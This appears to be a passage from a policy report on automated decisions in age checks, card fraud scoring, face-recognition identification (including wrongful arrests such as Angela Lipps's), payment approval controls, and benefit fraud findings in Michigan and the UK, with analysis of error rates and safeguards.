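Age checks use a one-sided version of the referral zone. Many laws now require websites to keep out under-18s, and software can estimate a person's age from a photograph without identifying them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, describes the usual arrangement, in which the service sets a *challenge age* above the legal limit and admits anyone whose estimated age reaches it. Everyone else goes to a stronger check, such as an identity document scan or a credit card check. For a legal limit of 18, a challenge age of 25 has become standard. The model can admit people on its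 own but cannot refuse anyone, so the referral zone covers every estimate below 25.

The seven-year margin is there because the estimates are rough. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, NIST's continuing test of such software, found that even strong algorithms misjudged the age of people between 18 and 24 by two to three years on average. The table gives the test's results for different margins, as updated in August 2025, for an algorithm from Regula, one of the best performers, on photographs taken in US immigration offices. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated share of adults whose true age is below the challenge age, all of whom a perfect estimator would refer.

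| Challenge age | Under-18s admitted (NIST's weighted rate) | Adults referred | Adults a perfect estimator would refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% | 24.1% |

Raising the challenge age from 22 to 25 cuts the number of minors admitted to a seventh and nearly doubles the number of adults referred. Raising it from 28 to 31 sends another 6.5% of adults to a further check with no measurable benefit. The last two columns are nearly the same, so almost all the inconvenience comes from the margin rather than the algorithm. A better algorithm would spare few adults the further check unless the service also lowered the challenge age.

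The rates for adults count every age from 18 to 71 equally, but a website used mainly by students would refer most of its users. The rate for minors is also better for comparing margins than for predicting how many will get in, because the risk is concentrated among the oldest minors. At a challenge age of 25, Regula's algorithm admitted 0.1% of 14-year-olds, 1.2% of 16-year-olds and 2.4% of 17-year-olds, who are probably also the most likely to try. The same margin does not protect everyone equally, since the algorithm admitted 7% of 17-year-old women born in East Africa but only 0.3% of 17-year-old men born there.

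More recent results still show a need for a margin. In May 2026, a new Dermalog algorithm had the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25 (1.7%), according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. This is higher than the 0.3% in the table, presumably because the two figures average over different groups of minors.

Repeated tries are a problem here too. When Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on a one-minute video of one man, the estimates varied considerably from frame to frame and tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses. A 17-year-old with a 2.4% chance of passing on each of five independent tries would get in 11% of the time. Real tries with the same face are not independent, because some teenagers look 25 every time and most never do, but a service still has good reason to limit retries. The NIST test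 didn't cover live sessions where people can try again, or disguises and cosmetics, so a service has to measure those effects itself.

This design works better for an age limit of 18 than for a lower one. Rijo reports that, according to Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, current methods separate adults from under-18s reasonably well, but far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. With a limit of 16 and the same seven-year margin, a service would refer everyone who looked younger than 23. Many 16- and 17-year-olds would also have no credit card to use instead.

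### Card payments: models that decide alone

Payment cards show that an institution can let models decide alone at very large scale if the system around them absorbs their errors. When someone pays by card, the network sends the request to the issuer, the bank that provided the card. Visa said in 2019 that its models examine more than 500 attributes of each transaction in about a millisecond and send the issuer a risk score. The issuer then approves the purchase, declines it, or flags it for follow-up with the cardholder. In this report's terms, Visa supplies a verdict, and the issuer has authorized in advance a class of purchases that its software may approve.

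Human review of every debit or prepaid card purchase would not be worth its cost. US networks processed 100.7 billion of these transactions, worth $4.7 trillion, in 2023, according to a summary of Federal Reserve data by the law firm Orrick (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* puts that year's fraud losses, on cards from the large banks it covers, at 17.6 cents per $100. At that rate, the average purchase of about $47 carries about eight cents of expected fraud. Even if reviewers caught every fraud, each review would have to cost less than that to save money, and it would still delay the customer at the till.

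Several arrangements keep the remaining errors small. Credit and daily spending limits cap what a thief can take. The issuer can treat doubtful purchases as a referral zone and text the cardholder, who knows whether they are genuine. Cardholders also see every charge on their statements. If they dispute one, the issuer can reverse the payment and take the money back from the merchant's bank, a process called a chargeback. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan (2016) found in *Chargebacks* that about half of all chargebacks are due to fraud.

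US law then limits what a customer can lose. A cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use of a credit card. For a stolen debit card, the limit is $50 if the customer reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, and usually $500 after that. A debit card customer who ignores a statement for more than 60 days can lose more.

The protection is incomplete. According to the Federal Reserve, cardholders bore 21.8% of debit card fraud losses in 2023, up from less than 2% in 2011. Merchants bore 49.9% and issuers 28.3%. Total losses rose from 7.8 to 17.6 cents per $100 between 2011 and 2023, so cardholders' losses per dollar spent grew more than twentyfold. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) does not identify the cause, but cites research showing that financially vulnerable people are more likely to suffer fraud and to end up bearing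 the loss.

Comparisons with other countries suggest that fraud losses depend more on the surrounding payment system than on how purchases are scored. Hayashi calculated that in-person debit card fraud in the US in 2023 was 14.2 cents per $100 on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, and 5.1 cents on the smaller networks that grew out of cash machines. Australia's rate was 1.0 cent and the European Economic Area's was 0.7, with credit cards included. PINs probably explain part of the difference. They are routine in Europe and Australia and traditional on the smaller US networks, but much less common elsewhere in the US. A PIN check stops a thief with a copied card regardless of how the purchase is scored.

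Declining genuine purchases also costs money. If fraud made up 0.18% of purchases, roughly its share of their value, the insurer's model from the start of this section would be right about only one decline in 13. Card issuers use better models and stricter thresholds, but false declines are still common. About 33 million US adults had a genuine purchase declined in one year, according to a 2015 report by the research firm Javelin that Digital Transactions covered. Javelin put the lost sales at $118 billion, compared with $9 billion of card fraud.

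That comparison overstates the cost of false declines. A merchant who loses a $100 sale keeps the goods and loses only the profit, and many customers pay with another card or buy the item elsewhere. If merchants' margins averaged 10%, the $118 billion in sales would represent about $12 billion in profit, which is still more than the fraud.

Issuers have a reason to decline too many purchases. On a $100 debit purchase, a large issuer earns a fee of about 23 cents, but would lose about $28 to fraud if it bore the average share of the loss. If the issuer considers only that purchase, it gains by declining whenever the chance of fraud is above 0.8%, even though more than 99 in 100 customers at that threshold are honest. The merchant and the customer bear most of the cost of those refusals.

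The prospect of losing the customer restrains issuers from declining purchases too readily. American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* reports that Fiserv, which provides card services to banks, found that among cards with two or more false declines, the number of active cards fell by 20% and monthly spending fell by 15%. Customers whose purchases look suspicious may differ from others in ways that explain part of the drop. Still, an issuer that counts even a modest sum for lost business will accept a higher chance of fraud before declining a purchase. If it expects each false decline to cost it $5 in future business, the break-even chance of fraud on the $100 purchase rises from 0.8% to about 16%.

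## Certifying who someone is

Card issuers can let models decide alone partly because a bank can refund a wrong charge. Mistakes about identity are harder to undo. Once one office has linked a name to a face, later offices tend to accept the name, and they may lend money in that name or jail the person who has it.

### What a face match can establish

*Identity proofing* means establishing that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the applicant, as banks and benefit agencies do when someone first applies. It often includes face verification, a one-to-one comparison. Face identification searches a database without starting from a claimed identity. Both methods leave questions unanswered even when the software makes no mistake.

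| Task | Question | What a correct answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity proofing | Does this identity exist, and is the applicant its owner? | Whether the owner is entitled to what they are asking for |
| Face verification | Do these two pictures show the same person? | Whether the stored picture belongs with the claimed name |
| Face identification | Which stored faces look most like this one? | Whether the right person is in the database at all |

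Face recognition software converts each picture into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person usually produce similar lists. In a search, the software compares the list for the person in the video with the list for every picture in the database, then ranks the pictures by similarity. Some picture always ranks first, so if the person is not in the database, the top result is whoever resembles them most.

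The operator can set a minimum score, so that a search with no close match returns nobody. Investigators often set the minimum low or leave it out, because they would rather look through wrong faces than miss the right one. That is a sensible way to produce leads, as long as everyone who later handles the name knows that the search would have returned one even without a close match.

A bigger database is more likely to contain the right person, but it also makes wrong candidates harder for people to reject by eye, because it is more likely to contain somebody else who looks very much like that person. The best match among 10,000 strangers may only vaguely resemble a suspect, but the best among hundreds of millions might fool the suspect's colleagues.

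### Angela Lipps

In July 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps outside her home in Tennessee. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, about 1,000 miles away, wanted her for bank fraud. She spent more than five months in jail, until the case against her collapsed on Christmas Eve.

The evidence began with a fake ID that a woman had used at several banks around Fargo. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports, citing the lawsuit that Lipps filed in September 2026, that an investigator in neighboring West Fargo ran the picture on the ID through face recognition software, which picked out a photograph of Lipps from social media. Starting from that picture added another weakness, because a forger can put anyone's picture on a card, and even a correct match identifies only the person in the picture.

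West Fargo's police chief said the software had found a "potential suspect with similar features" to Lipps, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma*. That fairly describes what a search can find. West Fargo passed the information to Fargo, where a detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driver's license photo, then requested a warrant.

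At each later step, somebody could have consulted a source other than her face.

| Step | What it relied on | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| West Fargo's search | The picture on a fake ID | A comparison with the woman in the video |
| The detective's comparison | Video, social media and license photos | Differences in build, facial features and tattoos, which the lawsuit alleges |
| The warrant request | The match and the comparison | Any record of where Lipps was on the days of the thefts |
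| The decision to charge | The detective's account | A prosecutor asking what else tied her to Fargo |
| Almost four months in a Tennessee jail | The warrant | Her statement that she had never been to North Dakota, if anyone had followed it up |
| Jail in North Dakota, on a $100,000 bond | The charges | Her bank records, which ended the case |

Lipps's bank records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. The bank made these records before anyone suspected her, and they had nothing to do with what she looked like, though a card purchase does not prove who held the card. Her lawyer got the records by asking her for them, and the police could have sought them before the arrest.

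Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, pointed out that prosecutors had reviewed the case and found enough evidence to charge her, but their review added no new evidence. The Tennessee jail was no better placed to catch the mistake. When one US state holds a prisoner for another, its courts generally leave the question of guilt to the state that issued the warrant. They check that the prisoner is the person named in the warrant, and Lipps was that person.

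Alleged probation violations in an earlier, unrelated case caused part of the delay in Tennessee, so not all of her time in jail was due to the match. Fargo denies her allegations and has asked a federal court to dismiss her $10 million suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). The prosecution ended without prejudice, so North Dakota could charge her again.

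Zibolski conceded "investigative errors" in March 2026. He said that his department did not have face recognition software and would not have allowed the use of West Fargo's, which it has since prohibited. An audit of the face recognition models Fargo owned would therefore have found none, even though such a model had supplied the name on a Fargo warrant. The ban removes one source of bad leads, but it does not by itself require a detective who gets a lead elsewhere to find evidence beyond a resemblance.

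### How a lead hardens into an identification

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) listed 14 people, including Lipps, whom US police had wrongly arrested after relying on a false face match. The first of these arrests was in February 2019. Most of the people in the known cases are Black, and tests have found higher false match rates for people of color, women, the young and the old.

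The list is a minimum, because people can complain about a search only if they find out about it. It omits, for example, a homeless man whom Miami police arrested in 2023 after a search with Clearview AI software, a case Reason mentions. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran and how many found the right person.

The fourteenth person, Kimberlee Williams, lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland when police arrested her in 2021 for bank fraud there. Her case shows how a name can seem to gain support as it passes from hand to hand:

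1. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, a national mailing list for police and private investigators.
2. Somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name and photograph.
3. The investigator told police in Montgomery County that "facial recognition software" had identified her, without explaining who had run the search or how.
4. A Montgomery County detective told a magistrate that Williams had been "identified" and that he had confirmed it by comparing photographs, according to the ACLU of Maryland.
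5. The investigator told police in two more counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was already a suspect in Montgomery County.

The later counties appeared to have two pieces of evidence, a recognition and another police force's investigation, but both came from a single search by someone nobody had identified. Meanwhile, detectives ignored the name on a fraudulent check, a lead that did not depend on her face.

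Montgomery County dropped its charges in October 2021, but Williams stayed in jail until December because the other counties had based their charges on the same match and she had to fight them separately. She spent six months in jail altogether.

### Why a second look at the same face adds little

In many of these cases, detectives and witnesses looked at the pictures and agreed with the software. Their agreement would be strong evidence if the police had found the suspect in some other way, such as through a fingerprint, because an innocent man found that way would be unlikely to look like the thief in the video. But a face search selects people for their resemblance, so even an innocent man it finds is likely to look like the thief.

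Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit out of a photo lineup 80% of the time, an innocent person of ordinary appearance 5% of the time, and an innocent lookalike 60% of the time. Suppose also that, before the lineup, there is an even chance that the suspect is guilty. The witness's choice then multiplies the odds of guilt by:

chance of picking the suspect if guilty / chance of picking the suspect if innocent

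For a suspect whom police found through a fingerprint, this ratio is 0.80/0.05, or 16, and the chance of guilt rises from 50% to 94%. For a suspect they found through a face search, it is 0.80/0.60, or 1.3, and the chance rises only to 57%, even though the witness is just as honest and observant.

The other pictures in the lineup can make things worse, because a witness will tend to choose the search's best candidate if the others look less like the culprit. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind. One was the arrest of Robert Dillon, a Florida man accused of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his lawsuit, the software listed him among possible matches, and the investigating officer treated this as a near-certain identification. A restaurant employee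 then picked him out of a lineup.

Officers who compare the pictures themselves usually know which one the software chose, so automation bias adds to the problem. Hiding the software's choice would help, but officers could still mistake an innocent lookalike for the suspect.

A second look is much more useful for ruling people out. The search selects for similar faces, so height, weight and tattoos remain independent evidence. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and the suspect in the picture did not look pregnant. A reviewer looking for reasons to reject these matches could have found them in the images.

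Detroit police may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup, under the settlement of a lawsuit by Robert Williams, another man on the list. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law. These rules go beyond requiring two pieces of evidence, since they do not count a lead and a lineup as two.

### The Osorio ruling

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky considered whether the US Constitution requires more than a face recognition match for an arrest. Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, who had him arrested for check fraud after a match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, quotes him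 as ruling that constitutional protections forbid an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

Meredith also rejected, for now, Kilmer's claim to qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer had argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation. If other courts follow Meredith, detectives will find it harder to argue that the law on face matches is too new for them to have known it.

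The case is still at an early stage. As in the Cigna ruling, the judge took the plaintiff's allegations as true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the evidence may show that he did more than Osorio alleges. A trial judge's ruling also does not bind other courts.

The word "uncorroborated" leaves open what counts as corroboration. If a detective's own glance at two photographs is enough, almost any arrest after a face search would satisfy the rule, including Lipps's. The rule would have prevented many of the arrests on the ACLU's list if it requires evidence independent of the resemblance.

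Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that the court would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he reached his conclusion. Judges who issue warrants are supposed to be an independent check on the police, but they usually see only what the police give them. Cleveland police got a judge's approval to search a murder suspect's home without disclosing that they had relied on face recognition. The software had returned "multiple photos of multiple people", according to the ACLU of Ohio. The trial judge threw out the evidence from the search, and prosecutors appealed.

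According to Osorio's complaint, Florence already had a policy that a face match is only a lead and cannot establish who someone is. Nothing in the workflow enforced that policy. A warrant form with a required field for evidence other than the match would have been harder to overlook than the policy, and the judge would have seen that the field was empty.

### Mobile Fortify

Police departments usually at least describe a facial recognition match as a lead. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reportedly treats a match from Mobile Fortify, a phone app its officers use, as more than a lead. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases for a name and immigration records.

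Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told lawmakers that the agency treats an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said officers could rely on the match even if a birth certificate contradicted it. The public evidence for this policy is his account, not a published ICE rule. Clearview, by contrast, requires police to acknowledge that its results are "indicative and not definitive", according to Biometric Update.

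ICE has a reasonable argument for not treating a birth certificate as conclusive, since it has no photograph and the person holding it may have borrowed it. But the match can also be wrong, so an officer who finds the two in conflict has a reason to look for further evidence. A rule that the match always overrides the certificate removes the most obvious chance to discover that the match is mistaken.

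Facial recognition can misidentify people. During a 2025 immigration raid in Oregon, officers scanned a detained woman's face with an app that gave two different names, both wrong. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reported this from the testimony of a Customs and Border Protection official. One incident is little evidence of how often the app fails. But officers could see a problem without knowing who she was, because the app had given two names for one person. A system could scan each person twice and treat different results as a failure to identify them, although two matching results could both be wrong.

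Even a correct name does not settle a person's immigration status. At best, the app finds the right file, which may be out of date or may never have recorded that the person became a citizen. Treating a match as definitive proof of status therefore assumes that the app identified the right person and that the file is accurate, and it gives the person no opportunity to contest either assumption.

Other agencies in the same department work differently. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and about 25 other advocacy groups wrote to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to object to ICE's practice. They point out that CBP, which developed Mobile Fortify, does not treat a match as definitive and checks government identity documents when there is a problem with the match. Airport security staff do the same. A 2023 DHS directive also forbids using face identification as the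 "sole basis for law or civil enforcement related actions", and EPIC asked whether it was still in force.

Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026 over its immigration operations, and their complaint challenges the app's face scans, among other tactics. The same month, Thompson introduced a bill that would largely confine the app to ports of entry. In February, a federal judge restricted warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon. That order offers some protection regardless of what the app displays, but it does not address how much weight a match deserves.

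### When the applicant supplies both pictures

In the arrest cases, the software picked out the wrong person. Remote identity proofing can fail even when the software is right.

Many banks and agencies let people prove who they are from home. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. California used the company ID.me to run this check on people claiming unemployment benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic. Eric Jaklitch, a New Jersey man, passed it by uploading forged driver's licenses that combined other people's details with his own photograph, so his selfies matched the licenses. A federal court later sent him to prison for the fraud.

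A perfect face matcher would have accepted Jaklitch too, because he was the man on the card. It would not have established that the card was genuine. Many proofing systems also run a *liveness* test, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera instead of a printed photo or a mask. Jaklitch was a live person, so this test would not have exposed him either.

A designer who treats the license and the selfie as independent evidence will badly underestimate the risk. Suppose a forged license passes the document check 5% of the time, and the face software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000. If the two checks were independent, a fraudster would pass both about once in 200,000 attempts. But a fraudster who puts his own face on the forgery will pass the face check almost every time. His chance of passing both is close to one in 20, about 10,000 times higher, and improving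 the face software would hardly change it.

The second source must be one the applicant does not control. The agency could ask the office that issued the license whether the name, number and photograph match its records. It could send a code to an address already in government records. Sending it to an address from the application would repeat the mistake in Meta's recovery tool. The agency could also compare each selfie with those of earlier applicants to find the same face under different names. Face identification is well suited to this, provided that a match leads to a further check rather than an automatic refusal, since honest applicants can look alike.

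A face match can be acted on without human review when the stored picture comes from a reliable source, as it does at airport passport gates. The gate reads a photograph from the passport's chip and checks a digital signature to confirm that the issuing country put it there and nobody has altered it since. It then compares the photograph with the traveler's face and opens if the two match and the traveler's records raise no other concern. A rejected traveler goes to an officer, so a false reject usually causes a delay of a few minutes. The gates can still be fooled by a person who resembles the owner of a stolen passport, or by someone who tricked the issuing office into accepting a blended picture of two people, but a thief can't do what Jaklitch did and simply insert his own face.

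### What the rules require

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require two separate checks, and Jaklitch's forgeries exploited the difference between them. A service must *validate* the evidence by establishing that it is genuine and that its details agree with a reliable source. It must also *verify* that the applicant is the person the evidence describes, which is the only check that matching a selfie to a license performs.

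When a service uses face comparison for proofing, the guidelines allow at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons and one false rejection in 100. Independent testers must examine the software, including its performance for different demographic groups. The service must also guard against fake images, whether an attacker holds them up to the camera or feeds them directly into the software.

At the permitted rate of false rejections, a program with a million genuine applicants could turn away 10,000 at the first attempt. The guidelines therefore include ways to prove identity without an automated face comparison, such as returning a code sent to a validated address. They also provide for *trusted referees*, trained staff who can help people without the usual documents, and for *applicant references*, people who vouch for an applicant. When someone complains about a decision, staff must be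 able to override the outcome an automated support tool produced.

A fallback needs to be about as hard to cheat as the main route, since an attacker will choose the easier one. If the alternative to a selfie is a video call in which an employee compares the applicant with the same unvalidated license, Jaklitch would pass that too.

The guidelines allow users to log in to an existing account with a face or fingerprint only if they also use a physical device they have, such as a phone. Faces are not secret, so recognizing one should not be enough to give access to an account.

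The EU's AI Act deals with searches. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance by comparing them with a database. The organization using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule has important limits:

- It does not cover systems that only verify a claimed identity, such as the passport gate.
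- EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate.
- It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027.

The possible waiver covers the uses in which a false match can deprive someone of their liberty. Article 26(10) partly fills this gap by forbidding police who search recorded images after the event from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

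The two-person rule would also achieve little if both people only compared the same two photographs. Working separately prevents one reviewer from copying the other, but an innocent lookalike can fool them both. An organization could use the same staff time better by having one person examine the photographs for differences while the other, without seeing them, checks where the candidate was at the time.

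### A checklist for identity decisions

1. **Write down the question.** Record whether the system is proofing an identity, verifying a claim or searching for an unknown person, and don't use the answer to one as the answer to another.
2. **Trace the stored picture to its source.** If the applicant supplied it, confirm it with the issuer or through a digital signature before relying on a match.
3. **Keep the whole search result.** Store the other candidates, their scores, the minimum score, the database and the name of whoever ran the search. Pass these on with the name, so that "possible match" does not turn into "identified".
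4. **Look for reasons to reject the match.** Compare height, build, tattoos and anything else that the software did not use.
5. **Get evidence that the resemblance could not have produced.** Location records, fingerprints or the issuer's own files will do. A lineup or another look at the photographs will not.
6. **Show the person who authorizes the act everything.** This includes the use of face recognition and any evidence against the match.
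7. **Stop when sources conflict.** Neither a match nor a document should win automatically.
8. **Provide another route of similar strength.** People whom the software wrongly rejects need one, and attackers will look for a weaker one.
9. **Set a deadline for checking a denial.** If someone says that they were elsewhere, a named person should look at the records within days. When a match turns out to be wrong, that person should also tell every office that received it.

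## Approving payments, refunds and benefits

A company can know who its supplier is and still pay for goods that never arrived. Finance departments developed controls against this long before they had models, and designed them for payments that several people handle. A designer who gives payment approval to a model should know what each control does, because some can disappear without anyone deciding to remove them.

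### Three ordinary controls on money

*Three-way matching* compares the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice. If a company orders 100 chairs at $80 each, receives 90 and gets an invoice for 100, it pays $7,200 instead of $8,000. A buyer writes the order, the warehouse records the delivery, and the supplier writes the invoice, so a dishonest supplier would need help from inside the company to make all three agree. Matching works less well for services such as consulting, which have no delivery to count.

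*Dual approval* requires two people to approve a payment, usually above a set amount. It stops a dishonest or careless person from sending the money alone, provided that the second person checks the payment. In 2020 Citibank mistakenly sent Revlon's lenders about $900 million, even though three people had approved the payment.

The third control, the *call-back*, covers changes of bank details. When a supplier asks for payment to a new account, an employee phones the supplier on a number already on file to confirm the request. Confirming by email is not enough, because a fraudster who has broken into the supplier's mailbox will answer.

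### What disappears when one agent does everything

An agent with access to email, purchasing records and the payment system can do all of this work itself. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, warns that an agent able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments can combine under one identity duties that financial controls have kept separate for decades. The effect varies by control.

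| Control | What happens when one agent reads, approves and pays | What would preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way matching | Weakened, because one misreading can affect the whole comparison. Lost if the agent can also edit orders or delivery records | Ordinary code that compares records the agent cannot change |
| Dual approval | Lost, even if the agent uses two logins | An approver outside the agent, with access to the original documents |
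| Call-back | Lost if the agent takes the new account from the email and saves it | Code that contacts the supplier only through details already on file |

The agent may be better than the clerk it replaces and still make the process worse. If a clerk misses 10% of forged invoices, a manager misses 30% of those the clerk passes, and the call-back misses 20% of what remains, the company pays 0.6% of the forgeries. An agent that misses 2% misses a fifth as many forgeries as the clerk, but if no other check can stop its mistakes, the company pays more than three times as many forgeries as before.

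A model can still take part in a call-back by writing the message to the supplier or even making the phone call, as long as it cannot choose the number.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Public benefits agencies face the opposite temptation, to stop or reclaim money because records don't match. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which it had designed to decide as many parts of a claim as possible without staff. The 2023 federal appeals ruling *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (available on FindLaw) describes the fraud software as using "logic trees", fixed sequences of rules that people had written.

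*Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2018 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how a fraud finding was made, based on the claimants' complaint.

1. MiDAS compared employers' wage reports with claims. It averaged a person's pay over a whole quarter and assigned the average to every week, including weeks in which the person had truthfully reported no income.
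2. If the figures disagreed, the system sent a questionnaire to the person's online account, which many had stopped using. One question asked whether they had intentionally provided false information.
3. If the person did not reply within ten days, or chose the wrong answer, the system recorded deliberate fraud.
4. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times that amount. It could collect by taking wages and tax refunds.

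Averaging could make an honest claim look false. A worker might earn $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, lose her job, and claim $300 a week for the last six weeks. Spread over 13 weeks, her pay comes to $500 a week, so she appears to have worked while claiming. If she misses the questionnaire, she has to repay $1,800 in benefits and pay $7,200 in penalties.

According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It did not read what he had submitted until after it had taken the refund. It then declared its findings void and returned the money.

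The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed every finding that people had not appealed. It reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency first decided | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

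Overall, the agency reversed about 70% of the findings. Many accounts, including one by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), give a 93% error rate. That figure matches an earlier review of only 22,427 of the computer-only cases, so 85% is the better estimate for all of them.

According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so a reversal does not mean that the claimant was owed the money. The penalty depended on intent, and MiDAS had almost no evidence of that. It could find a disagreement between two records, which is some evidence of an overpayment.

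The investigators' lower reversal rate suggests that they helped, although they may also have received stronger cases. A 44% reversal rate is still very high, and wage averaging explains much of it. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals in this group to averaging, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. An investigator who accepted the averaged wages could study the file carefully and still confirm a false accusation. Some of these claimants may have worked while claiming benefits, because the agency reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly figures.

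The appeals were an earlier sign of trouble. A February 2016 state audit found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The audit also found that the backlog of all appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, FOX 17 (2016) reported, four months before the agency switched off the automatic decisions. But appeals could not correct most of the errors, because people had appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings.

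The agency would not have noticed the problem from its own accounts. The claimants alleged that its contingency fund grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016. Under the cost rule, an agency that counts only its own losses would have had no reason to pay for a check.

Repayment took years. In 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. After the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that claimants could seek damages for violations of the state constitution, the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement. The settlement covered only people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015.

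The two agency supervisors still in the *Cahoo* case won immunity in the 2023 ruling. The appeals court noted that the four remaining claimants had received notices and had 30 days to object before they lost anything. It did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices met constitutional standards. By 2018 Michigan had passed a law barring fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

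### Child benefit and the missing employment check

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose the benefit, but some never tell HMRC. In August 2025 HMRC began suspending payments to claimants whose flight records suggested that they had left the UK and not come back. It had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants by the end of October, when it stopped opening new cases under this procedure.

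In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which employers use to report wages, for signs that claimants were still working in the UK. This removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. A ministerial answer published by UK Parliament (2025) confirmed that HMRC then left out the check on around 23,500 enquiries "in order to streamline the process".

The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the UK's public spending watchdog, gives a fuller explanation. The experienced staff were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the PAYE check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. HMRC staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment. No senior official was responsible for the whole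 project.

Without the check, HMRC relied more heavily on travel data it knew was incomplete. The records included trips people had booked and then cancelled. They covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came back by ferry appeared never to have returned. Northern Ireland residents who flew out from home and came back through Dublin and across the land border also appeared to be still abroad.

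Most of the suspensions were wrong. The latest figures are in a letter from HMRC's chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). By 27 July 2026, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and found around 14,400 claimants eligible (61%) and 9,300 ineligible (39%). In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants were eligible.

Both totals are somewhat uncertain. After complaints in October, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so a few may have kept a benefit they should have lost. The standard procedure also ended payments to anyone who did not reply, and some of those people were probably eligible too. The number HMRC counted as ineligible fell from 9,600 in February to 9,300 in July as claimants challenged decisions.

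The missing check explains only part of the failure. HMRC ran a simplified version of it afterwards and automatically restored 5,327 payments, about 37% of the wrongful suspensions. If it had run that version beforehand, it would still have suspended around 18,400 people, about half of them eligible. Even in the pilot, which used the full check, HMRC found only 61% of the people it suspended to be ineligible. It still took the pilot's results as support for suspending payments immediately.

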